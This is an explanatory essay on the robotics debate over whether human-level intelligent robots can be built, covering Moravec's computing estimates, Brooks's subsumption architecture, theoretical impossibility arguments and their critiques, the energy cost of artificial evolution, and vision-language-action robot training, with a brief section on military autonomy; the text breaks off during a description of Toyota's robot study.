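# Can highly intelligent autonomous robots be built? The debate in robotics and what it means for military autonomy

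## What roboticists disagree about

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense and act on their surroundings. Since the 1950s, roboticists have argued over whether anyone can build a robot as broadly intelligent as a human, how, and how soon. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled in *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008) that experts of the 1950s thought robots would be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two, if somebody wrote the right software. The industrial arm came instead. General Motors put the first one to work in 1961, lifting aluminium casings (Moravec, *robotics*, Encyclopædia Britannica, 2003). It could do little more than repeat the motions its operators had set.

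The debate since then has mixed up three separate claims. A *claim of principle* is about whether a machine could ever have human-level general intelligence. A *claim of method* is about whether a particular approach, such as training on more data, can produce it. A *claim of timing* is about when it will arrive, if it does.

Some roboticists believe that highly intelligent robots are possible in principle but doubt popular claims about how and when they will be built. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a 2008 essay for *The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum special report, that people are themselves machines, made of biomolecules that obey physics and chemistry. He saw no reason in principle why engineers could not reproduce the rules that govern the brain in silicon and steel, if scientists learn them. But he thought that faster computers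 would not be enough without fundamental breakthroughs. Ten years later, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, he wrote that he suspected the job would take hundreds of years.

Different evidence bears on each claim. A robot's failure to fold a shirt is evidence against the method behind it, but not against the possibility of intelligent robots in principle. Even a convincing argument that computers can do whatever brains do would not establish when such robots will be built. Brooks also raises the possibility that a robot as intelligent as a human could exist, but that people might never build one because they are not intelligent enough, just as dolphins are intelligent but nobody expects them to design a robot dolphin. He does not think this is the most likely explanation for slow progress, and tends to believe that the problem is just very hard.

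### Autonomy and intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input while doing it. Autonomy does not require general intelligence, and in practice the two vary independently.

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set value and switches the heating on or off. It may do so for years without anyone touching it, so it is fully autonomous within its one task, but it has no general intelligence. A homing missile has a harder task, but still only one. After launch, its seeker detects heat or a radar reflection, and its guidance system steers towards the source without further human input. A missile that homes on hot engines cannot assess whether an engine belongs to an airliner.

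Warehouse robots have a longer history than most people suppose. In 1954 a driverless electric cart from Barrett Electronics began pulling loads around a grocery warehouse in South Carolina. Many of its descendants still follow signal-emitting wires in the floor, and those that steer by a few landmarks can lose their way, Moravec observed, when somebody shifts a bar code or blocks a corridor. Newer machines cope with more. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which he published in mid-2026, Brooks reports that his present company, Robust AI, has mobile robots all over North America that work without any remote operators. (This is a founder's account of his own product.)

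A driverless taxi has a wider range of abilities than a warehouse cart and deals with a far messier environment, but it is less autonomous than the cart when it has to wait for a person's help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm the choice, and that day the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes intersections blocked by stationary cars.

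A human soldier is the extreme case of high intelligence with limited autonomy. She can drive, give first aid, recognize fear in someone's face and interpret an order that no longer fits the situation. But she may need permission to fire, and while she waits for it, she has less autonomy than the missile has after launch.

Roboticists do not even agree on whether a machine needs autonomy to count as a robot. In a panel discussion from around 2010, transcribed in Discover's *The Rise of the Machines Is Not Going as We Expected*, Brooks defined a robot as something that senses the world, computes, and decides to take an action outside its own body. Red Whittaker of Carnegie Mellon had a broader definition that included the remote-controlled machines he had worked with in the cleanup of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

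The term "general-purpose robot" also causes trouble. It means a robot designed to do many different physical jobs in places that nobody has prepared for it with wires in the floor or markers on the walls. That is demanding, but it requires less than human-level intelligence. Moravec's "universal robots" were to start with the mental powers of a lizard. Owners could program them for almost any simple chore, but they would fail whenever something happened that their programs did not cover. A company could therefore succeed in selling a general-purpose robot without settling whether machines can think as people do.

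### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement are harder for computers than the tasks people consider intellectual. Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others made similar remarks in the 1980s. The best-known version is in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

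Moravec later put rough numbers on the gap in *The Universal Robot* (1991). He compared a computer that had calculated pi to more than a billion decimal places with William Shanks, who spent several years in the nineteenth century calculating 707 digits by hand and went wrong after the 527th. Moravec estimated that average computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

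Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have had to find food, escape predators and protect their young for hundreds of millions of years, and over that time natural selection has improved the parts of the brain that recognise things and guide movement. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People use the older skills without effort or awareness, so they underestimate how much computation it takes to see a cup. They are bad at the newer skills, such as arithmetic, which is why computers beat them at it. On Moravec's account, a person doing sums uses hundreds of billions of neurons for minutes on work that a few hundred, suitably rewired, could finish in milliseconds.

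The argument explains a pattern that had already appeared, but it is less clear whether it can predict the next one. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and cannot predict which ones will prove hard. Researchers have little reason to study tasks that are trivial for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, and leaving those tasks out may make the pattern look neater than it would across all tasks.

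Still, the pattern has held for manual dexterity. In 2008 Brooks named four abilities that a true general intelligence would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Language models have since made language look like the easy one. But in January 2026 Brooks wrote that the dexterity of humanoid robots in actual use would remain "pathetic" by human standards beyond 2036.

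### The main camps

Moravec represents those who expect growing computing power to produce human-level robots. He argues from the premises that biological structure and behaviour arise entirely from physical law, and that computers can simulate physical law. If both are true, a fast enough machine with the right programs could do what a nervous system does. In 2008 he put the necessary speed at about 100 trillion instructions per second and expected a freely moving machine with human intellect by 2040. He said that if robots still lacked some animal or human skill once their computers matched the power of a whole brain, he would conclude that brains have a fundamental ability that computers lack. He also thought that person-sized robots might be dusting and taking out the rubbish by 2010, but in mid-2026 Brooks wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot able to get around just about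 any American home. This delay counts against the claim that computing power is the main obstacle, but it does not refute either premise.

Brooks is among those who think such machines are possible but distant. He likes to compare the task to detecting gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first detected in 2015. In a survey, he gave 2200 as the year such machines would arrive, and later wished he had said 2300. He is equally doubtful about current methods, which he has compared to aeroplanes. A century of improvements to aeroplanes would not carry anyone into space, because rockets work on different principles, and he thinks AI may need a similarly different approach. He also holds that intelligence has to be coupled to a body. In the mid-1980s he stopped trying to have robots build internal models of their surroundings and instead wired sensors to motors through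 simple behaviours, such as avoiding an obstacle. Moravec complained that the resulting robots were erratic and that the approach offered no direct way to specify a long sequence of actions. Both men had a commercial stake in such questions. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which by his count has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and Moravec helped found Seegrid, whose warehouse vehicles navigate by the kind of internal map that Brooks had rejected.

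Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, doubts that computation can yield a mind at all. GlobalSpec's *Why AI is a Dangerous Dream* (2009) reproduces New Scientist's summary of its 2009 interview with him, which presents him as a former believer in artificial intelligence who had come to see it as a dangerous myth. In the interview, he said that sentience "could be a physical system that cannot be recreated by a computer". Advancing Technologies' *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2009), a blog post that quotes the remark, objects that such a claim needs evidence and that researchers had already reproduced parts of the brain's function. Moravec likewise argued that nobody had yet found the missing principle. Sharkey said only "could", and a doubt of that kind is hard to refute. It is weaker as an argument against intelligent robots, because sentience is the capacity to feel, while general intelligence,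 as defined above, is a matter of what a machine can do. A robot might handle any task without feeling anything. Sharkey also says, in a passage that Futurismic's *The dangerous dream of artificial intelligence* (2009) quotes, that robotics exploits a human readiness to see animals and people in machines. If he is right, an impressive demonstration is poor evidence of intelligence, whether or not intelligent machines are possible in principle.

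The newest camp, which includes several founders of current robot companies, expects robots to learn general ability from large sets of data. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports that today's entrepreneurs promise machines that can do everything a person can, and that investors are putting billions into the effort. The founders draw on the example of language models, which learned fluent conversation when engineers trained large neural networks on enormous quantities of text, without anyone writing out the rules. They reason that enough recordings of skilled movement might teach robots to use their hands in the same way. In 2003 Moravec considered it a limitation of neural networks that they required huge numbers of examples to learn simple relationships. The founders accept this requirement and propose to supply the examples. In *Why Today's Humanoids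 Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay of September 2025, Brooks argues that their investment will not produce the abilities they want. He disagrees with them only about method and timing. He expects plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, though he thinks they will look like neither today's models nor human beings.

### Why armed forces care

Armed forces already use machines with a good deal of autonomy and very little intelligence, so their question is how much more they can safely delegate. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though defence ministries have their own official definitions. If general intelligence is close, a commander might one day give such a weapon the kind of order a soldier gets and expect it to cope when the situation changes. If it is a century away, every such weapon will meet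 cases its designers did not foresee, and somebody has to decide where it may operate and who watches it. On the Discover panel, Brooks, whose company built military robots, did not expect the American military to give robots authority over targets in the short term. He added that machines might before long judge better than frightened nineteen-year-olds with guns, since a robot does not have to shoot first. Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University, who works on rescue robots, was more worried about the machines already in development. She said engineers were beginning to explain the behaviour of unmanned aircraft by saying that the system was autonomous and the environment unpredictable. Sharkey similarly feared in 2009 that armies would deploy robot soldiers that were not intelligent at all.

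## Arguments from theory that intelligent robots can or cannot be built

Some arguments about intelligent machines start from physics, the size of the brain, mathematics or the history of life, and do not depend on how well any particular robot works. The two most ambitious attempts to show that human-level intelligence is out of reach come from people who are not roboticists. Sceptics who build robots have mostly made the weaker claim that the usual method is wrong, or that it would cost too much.

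### People as machines

Brooks's 2008 essay, *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, makes the materialist argument that people are physical objects and that engineers could in principle reproduce anything that follows physical rules. If so, a machine as intelligent as a person is possible, and in a sense several billion already exist, since people are such machines. Brooks, the best-known sceptic in robotics, therefore accepts that intelligent robots are possible in principle, which is all the argument addresses. The essay also argues that powerful AI would not arrive suddenly, because it is already evolving alongside people.

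The existence of people shows that some physical system can be intelligent, but not that a computer can be, and almost every proposed robot would be controlled by a computer. To conclude that such a robot can be intelligent, a materialist needs the further premise that computers can reproduce whatever physical systems do.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed such a premise in 1985. The premise, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The Church-Turing thesis of 1936 covered only procedures that a person could carry out mechanically, step by step. Deutsch found that an ordinary computer could not perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he described a quantum computer that could.

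In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), neither of whom is a roboticist, reconstruct and then reject the argument that a computer could simulate a brain. According to this argument, the brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical law, and quantum mechanics describes how any closed system changes over time. A universal quantum computer could therefore simulate a brain to any desired precision.

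They answer that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They also point out that using the equation would require knowing H, the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Even a perfect simulation, they add, would only follow one brain through one course of events.

The point about measurement is hard to dispute, but it counts against copying a brain particle by particle, which roboticists do not plan to do. Moravec wanted programs that do the same job as a piece of nervous tissue, and Brooks wanted to learn the brain's rules. Landgrebe and Smith, who are strict materialists themselves, conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence because nobody can obtain the necessary models. They accept that simulation could still be possible in principle.

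Sharkey doubts that a computer can recreate sentience, which conflicts with Deutsch's principle. The principle is unproven, so the doubt is legitimate. But even if Sharkey is right and general intelligence needs sentience, which is a further assumption, engineers could still try to build an artificial brain out of something other than a digital computer. The materialist argument would apply equally to that machine. In a column for IEEE Spectrum, Brooks raised the related question of whether computation is the right way to think about cognition at all.

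### Moravec's estimate of the computing needed

If a computer can do the job, how fast does it have to be? Moravec's answer bears on method and timing. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because roboticists had already written programs that did similar work on camera images. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, describes a million nerve fibres leaving the retina, each of which reports on edges or motion in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina's work therefore comes to

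1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). A human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, the whole is worth 100 million MIPS.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. If so, the players' near-equality supported his estimate. The check is weak because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov applied to chess, and a hundredth would have sounded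 just as plausible.

The figure also depends on how one scales up. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* records an earlier calculation by number of neurons instead of volume, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second, a tenth of the later figure. Other estimates are much higher. A commentary on Serendip Studio, a science education site, objects that the retina's task is only one of many and that the brain is a vast parallel network. It assumes a trillion neurons at a million instructions a second each, which makes 10^18 instructions a second, ten thousand times Moravec's figure (the commentary mistakenly writes 10^18 MIPS, which is a million times more). But neurons cannot fire anywhere near a million times a second. A more cautious estimate might count ten signals a second through each of the brain's 100 trillion or more synapses, which comes to at least ten times Moravec's figure.

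A different objection is that cells do far more than detect edges. A contributor to a Physics Forums thread, also titled *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quoted a 1985 Byte magazine article in which John Stevens considered a complete simulation of a single retinal cell. Simulating one hundredth of a second of the cell's activity would have taken a Cray supercomputer at least several minutes. Moravec could reply that he only needed to reproduce the retina's output, and that programs already produced something like it. That reply works for the retina, but nobody had such programs for the rest of the brain, so nobody could check how many instructions they would take.

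Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is 100 trillion instructions a second. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. Nvidia rates it at about 105 trillion floating-point operations a second. The two units are not quite equivalent, because a graphics chip reaches its peak speed only when it performs the same operation on many numbers at once, and Moravec was rating general-purpose machines. Even if the difference were tenfold, ten cards would be enough. By his own estimate, then, Moravec was right when he predicted in 1998 that the hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

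The intelligent robot Moravec expected did not arrive with this hardware. His estimate may be too low, perhaps by the factor of ten or more that the synapses suggest. But large data centres passed even that higher level long ago, so the estimate would have to be wrong by many more factors of ten to explain much. More likely, the programs are missing, and fast hardware, though perhaps necessary, has not been enough without them. Moravec had reason to think the programs would follow the hardware. Robotics researchers had only computers of about 1 MIPS until 1990, and when their machines reached 100 MIPS in the middle of that decade, robots began to succeed at things like driving long distances at speed. The graphics card is a million times faster than those 100 MIPS machines, but there is still no robot that can do the housework in any home it is placed in.

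Moravec said that in such a case he would conclude that brains have some ability that computers lack. That conclusion would be premature, because researchers have had cheap hardware of the speed he specified for only a few years, and he may have set the speed too low.

If the missing piece is software, the hardware result makes progress hard to forecast. A post from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, asked whether somebody might find the "secret sauce" of AI when enough computing to run a human mind was already cheap and plentiful. Progress might then be very sudden, because the first program that worked could run on machines already on sale. Slow progress until now would be poor evidence that the slow pace would continue. Brooks's essay of the same year, by contrast, rejects the idea of a technological big bang, and the hardware figures do not establish either view.

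### Brooks's case against internal models

Brooks thought the programs themselves had the wrong design. The robots of the 1970s first built an internal model of the scene. As Moravec describes it, their programs used statistical formulas to find straight boundaries in a camera image, linked the lines into the outlines of probable objects, and calculated the joint angles an arm would need to grasp one. If an unexpected shadow or a cluttered background caused an error in the first step, every later step went wrong too. Late in the decade researchers added programs that reasoned about such complications, but the robots mostly still failed, in more complicated ways. In *Not Quite HAL 9000, But It Vacuums*, a Newsweek interview with Brooks, Baker (2008) notes that this top-down programming needed complete control over the robot's surroundings.

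Brooks set out his alternative in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He argued that a robot should keep looking at its surroundings rather than rely on a stored model, which goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chair. Like Moravec, he also drew on evolution, arguing that the long time life needed to produce capable animals suggested that this was harder than producing reason. He concluded that engineers should build complete but simple creatures and improve them in stages, always with a real body in a real environment, a requirement known as the embodiment thesis.

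Brooks called the resulting design the subsumption architecture. It consists of layers that all run at the same time. In one of his early robots, the lowest layer connected sonar readings to the motors so that the robot moved away from anything close. A second layer made it wander by picking a new random direction every few seconds. A third looked for distant places and steered the robot towards them. Each layer had its own path from sensors to motors, and a higher layer could override the signals of those below it. If a person stepped in front of the robot on its way to a doorway, the lowest layer turned it aside, and the highest then steered it back towards the door. No part of the robot had to recognise a person or work out a new plan. If the upper layers failed, the lowest would still keep the robot from running into things.

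Evidence suggests that many insects work in much this way, as do parts of larger nervous systems. The Roomba used the same idea commercially. It spirals over open floor, bounces along the edges of a room, backs away from stairs, and escapes tight corners by turning and backing up in various ways. This lets it cover most of a room without knowing the room's shape.

Adding more layers may not be enough to produce human abilities. The erratic behaviour that Moravec complained of comes from brief sensor errors, which matter little in a vacuum cleaner but are dangerous in a large machine. In a 1991 reply, *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that many human activities depend on things that are not present to be sensed. A robot in the kitchen that has to fetch a fuse from the cellar cannot sense the cellar, so it needs some record of where the cellar is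 and what to fetch there. Such a record is an internal model.

Brooks responded by continuing to build robots, and in the 1990s his group made Cog, a human-sized humanoid that sat and acted in the world. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, on the website Edge, he said that people found Cog eerily human although there was very little inside it. When it heard a sound, its eyes jumped towards the source and its head followed, which was enough to give people a sense of human presence. Their reaction rather supports Sharkey's warning about how readily people see minds in machines, and it is not evidence that layered control scales up.

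The embodiment thesis does not require the architecture. A roboticist may agree that intelligence needs a body and still give the robot a map, as the makers of many warehouse vehicles do. Language models, which have no bodies, are evidence against the strongest version of the thesis, that nothing without a body could reason or converse. They are much weaker evidence about robots that have to use their hands, where Brooks's doubts about learning without a sense of touch apply. These disagreements are about how to build intelligent robots, and Brooks never offered the thesis as a reason they could not exist.

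### Know-how and rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, made a related argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Experienced drivers decide when to change gear by responding to the whole situation, not by consulting rules. They acquired this skill through practice and mostly cannot put it into words. Computer programs of the time consisted of explicit rules, so Dreyfus concluded that such programs would never have human skill, however many rules programmers added.

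Dreyfus's argument was strong as an objection to hand-written rules. Programs made of rules that experts had dictated worked only in very narrow areas, and the builders of learning robots now largely agree with it. But the argument fails as an objection to every possible computer, because a computer can follow rules at one level without being given rules for the task itself. A neural network follows exact rules of arithmetic, yet nobody has to write down rules for driving to train one to drive. Similarly, a human driver's neurons obey physical laws, which are not rules for driving.

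Landgrebe and Smith direct a version of the argument at learning machines. They hold that practical intelligence operates below the level of consciousness, that it dominates human behaviour, and that no suitable training data for it could ever exist. But people do not need to be conscious of a skill to leave a record of it. Cameras and motion sensors can record a cook's hand movements whether or not the cook can explain them. Such recordings leave out a great deal, including most of what the hands feel, but this is a reason to build better sensors and falls far short of showing that the data can never exist.

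### Attempts to prove that learning cannot work

The main argument of Landgrebe and Smith is mathematical and depends on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at a great many cases at once. As an example of a process that is not ergodic, they use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds with equal numbers of wins and losses, a player who started with £100 has about 52 pence. The average over all possible players is over £13,000 because a few are extremely lucky, so it is a poor guide to what will happen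 to any one player.

Machine learning depends on averages of this kind. Engineers adjust a model until its average error on a set of examples is small, and they expect a similarly small error in use if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings are complex systems that never settle into a fixed distribution. In their view, the cases a robot meets will keep differing from those in its training, so a small error in training does not guarantee a small error in use. They therefore conclude that machines cannot have general intelligence.

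The conclusion is much stronger than the premises allow, because lacking a guarantee of success does not make failure certain. Landgrebe and Smith also hold that the human brain copes with such processes without preparation, and they call this coping intelligence. On their own materialist view, the brain is a physical system that developed in the past and deals with a future unlike that past, so they would have to explain what it has that no machine could have. They answer that the human mind cannot produce mathematics that captures a complex system as a whole. But they accept that partial models exist and work, and a robot might handle a very wide range of tasks with only such models. Their definition also makes all of inanimate nature complex, yet people have long built machines that work outdoors.

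Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made a more technical argument in 2024. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claimed to have formally proved that nobody can build human-like AI in practice by learning from data. They are cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers, and none lists an affiliation in robotics.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation with something that a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and any learning method is allowed, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation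 s, the program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation and ε(n) is a margin that can be small but must not shrink too fast as n grows. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, of which 4 are human-like in each situation. Random choice would succeed 0.39% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to do only a little better. The learning method does not even have to find such a program every time.

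Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the task is nevertheless intractable, meaning that the time it takes becomes impractically long as situations become more complicated. For a situation described by n bits, a tractable method might need n³ steps, or a million steps for 100 bits. A method that needs 2^n steps would need about 10^30 for 100 bits, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second some 40,000 years.

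The proof is by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives pairs (x, y), where x is a string of bits and y is 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short and efficient program predicts y from x every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must work out which. This sounds easy, but it follows from a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara that the puzzle is NP-hard. A fast way to solve it would yield fast ways to solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has ever found one. (Nearly all computer scientists believe that none exists, though this too is unproven.)

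Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. A solver could run it several times on the puzzle's pairs, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and then test the resulting programs on fresh pairs and keep the best. If that program beat chance, the perfect program would have to exist; otherwise it would not. The puzzle would have a fast solution after all, so there can be no such learning method.

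Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, though they do not deny that human-like AI is possible in principle. They extend this conclusion to substantial parts of the mind, such as perception and language, and to attempts to assemble a mind from separately learned pieces. They also conclude that today's impressive systems are "decoys". In the Dutch trade publication Computable, van Rooij used the stronger word "impossible", but the published argument is about method and has consequences for when human-like AI could be built.

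Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced an error in the proof to the distribution D. D is human behaviour in the description of Dr Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including the artificial ones in the puzzle. A learning method could therefore work well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle without contradiction. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

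Guerzhoy, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, shows the problem with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. Learning to tell dark images from bright ones would also be intractable, although telling them apart takes a single comparison. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure too. Anyone learning to predict a person's chess moves, for example, can begin by discarding the illegal ones.

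Guerzhoy is unconvinced by one possible defence of the proof, that human behaviour includes the hard cases because a person with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure. Learning may become much easier if the examples include the working on the paper, but without it some tasks become impossible for an uninteresting reason, as when a person encrypts messages with a secret key that the learner never sees. He also notes that real learning methods have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that learned ImageNet had biases that suit natural images. Nobody knows whether suitable biases exist for human behaviour in general, and Guerzhoy does not claim that they do or that the proof cannot be repaired.

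His objection succeeds against the proof as published. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which does not exist. The repaired proof would also apply only indirectly to robots, because a machine could be good at a wide range of tasks without doing any of them as a person would.

### The cost of evolving intelligence

A child learns to behave like a human being from a few years of experience, but with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Engineers could try to get the same head start by letting programs evolve in a computer. They would vary the programs at random, keep those that perform best, and repeat. This method is attractive because nobody would have to understand how intelligence works. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that if it ever produced an AI, engineers could soon extend the process to produce a better one.

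In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* (2014), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, asked how much energy artificial evolution would take. He first estimated how much energy natural evolution used to produce human beings, measured in exajoules (EJ). An exajoule is a billion billion joules, and people used about 539 EJ in 2010. His upper bound was all the energy that living things have captured from sunlight. This is about 3,000 EJ a year for the 390 million years since plants spread over the land, and 1,500 EJ a year for the 3 billion years before that, when life existed only in the sea. The total is about 5.7 trillion EJ.

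For a lower bound, Winfield counted only the direct ancestors of human beings, in seven stages from single-celled organisms to hominids. At each stage he multiplied the energy an individual uses before reproducing by the population size and the number of generations. He arrived at about 8,000 EJ, but his multiplication appears to be wrong by a factor of ten. For the hominids, multiplying 46.5 million kilojoules by 1,000 individuals and 400,000 generations gives 18.6 EJ, not the 186 EJ in his table. The other stages show the same error. On his own assumptions, the lower bound is therefore about 790 EJ, or a year and a half of human energy use. The upper bound is several billion times larger, and Winfield thinks nobody can know where the true figure lies between them, because nobody can tell how much of the rest of life on Earth was necessary for people to evolve.

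He then considered the energy needed for evolution inside computers, which is the number of generations times the population times the energy to simulate and test one individual. The most complex robot controllers anyone had evolved had about 100 artificial neurons. A typical run might test 100 simulated robots in each of 1,000 generations, which takes an ordinary workstation ten hours and 9,000 kilojoules. He estimated that a brain as complex as a human one would take 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy to simulate and test.

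In the blog post *Estimating the energy cost of evolution*, Winfield (2014) put the energy needed for one human-level individual at 0.1 EJ. He multiplied this by a million to allow for populations, generations, other species evolving alongside and failed attempts. The result was 100,000 EJ, nearly 200 years of the world's energy use.

That figure could be much too high or much too low. In the workstation example, 9,000 kilojoules for 100,000 trials is 90 joules a trial. Multiplying this by 10^10 to 10^12 gives at most about 10^14 joules for a human-level individual, a thousandth of the blog post's figure. A million such trials would use at most two months of the world's energy. But Winfield expected the true multiplier to be higher, since a more complex creature takes longer to test. He also called the factor of a million very optimistic, and it certainly is, since a controller with 100 neurons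 already takes 100,000 trials.

It also assumes that an artificial mind needs about as many neurons and synapses as a human one. Winfield wrote that this assumption was almost certainly not safe, but that it was all he had to go on. Sandberg (2016), who is not a roboticist, questions it in *Energetics of the brain and AI* for AI that people design from scratch. Such a system might work directly with higher-level representations and skip the billions of neural firings underneath, so its energy needs might have little to do with a brain's. He sees no reason to expect them to match unless the human way of thinking is the best or the easiest to implement.

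Winfield could accept this, because he was arguing against evolution as a shortcut, which engineers who design or train their machines do not use. His second objection to the shortcut does not depend on energy. Organisms became complex by competing with one another and changing their environments, so engineers who wanted evolution to produce a mind would have to simulate whole ecosystems of creatures evolving together for long enough for a mind to evolve. He wrote that nobody had yet learned how to do that.

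## Controlled tests of robots that learn from examples

Training robots on recorded examples avoids the difficulties of artificial evolution. Since 2025, several teams have run experiments large enough to give partial answers about whether this training works. The results bear mainly on what the founders of today's robot companies claim about learning from data as a method.

### How a vision-language-action model works

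Most of these robots run a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. To build one, engineers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text, largely from the internet, until it can do things like answer questions about a photograph. This model has never controlled a robot, but it has some ability to connect the word "mug" with mugs of any shape or colour. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA that the robotics company Physical Intelligence built from Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

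People then supply examples of movement, mostly by teleoperation (controlling the robot from a distance). While an operator makes the robot fold a towel, a computer records the camera images, the position of every joint and the operator's commands many times a second. Somebody labels the recording with an instruction such as "fold the towel". The result is a long list of situations, each paired with what a person did in it, much like the examples Dr Ingenia draws in the argument of van Rooij and colleagues. Recordings are slow and expensive to make, so they are far scarcer than text.

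In training, engineers adjust the network until it assigns a high probability to the operators' movements. In symbols, they look for the parameters θ that maximise the average, over all the recordings, of

log π_θ(a_t, …, a_{t+H} | o_{t−T}, …, o_t, C_t)

where the o's are the latest camera images and joint positions, C_t is the instruction, and the a's are the commands for the next H steps. A network that simply predicted the average command would cause trouble. If half the operators reached around a bottle on the left and half on the right, the average would hit the bottle. Many VLAs therefore start with random numbers and refine them in a few rounds (five in π0.7) into one definite movement of the kind that people made.

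The network predicts a short sequence of movements at a time. For π0.7 this is 50 steps, or one second on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, and then the network makes a new prediction from new images, so the robot can correct its course two or three times a second. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind runs the main network in a data centre, and a smaller decoder on the robot turns its output into movements.

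New images allow a robot to correct mistakes. If a cup slips out of the gripper, the next images show it lying on the table, and the next prediction starts from there. But this helps only if the network has learned what to do about a fallen cup. Skilled operators seldom drop cups, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovery.

Physical Intelligence therefore added failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and recordings of its earlier models to the training data for π0.7. To keep the model from imitating the failures, the company labelled recordings by speed, by quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and by whether the robot was making a mistake. When the model is in use, its instructions always specify quality 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained one model with labels and one without on each of four sets of laundry recordings: the best 30%, the best 50%, the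 best 80% and all of them. The models with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while more data sometimes made the models without labels worse.

### Toyota's blind comparison

Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) tested whether a robot does better at a task if it has also trained on hundreds of others. "Large behaviour model" is the institute's name for a network trained on many physical tasks, in this case on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations that included more than 500 tasks from its own collection. The baseline was a network of the same design trained only on the task being tested.

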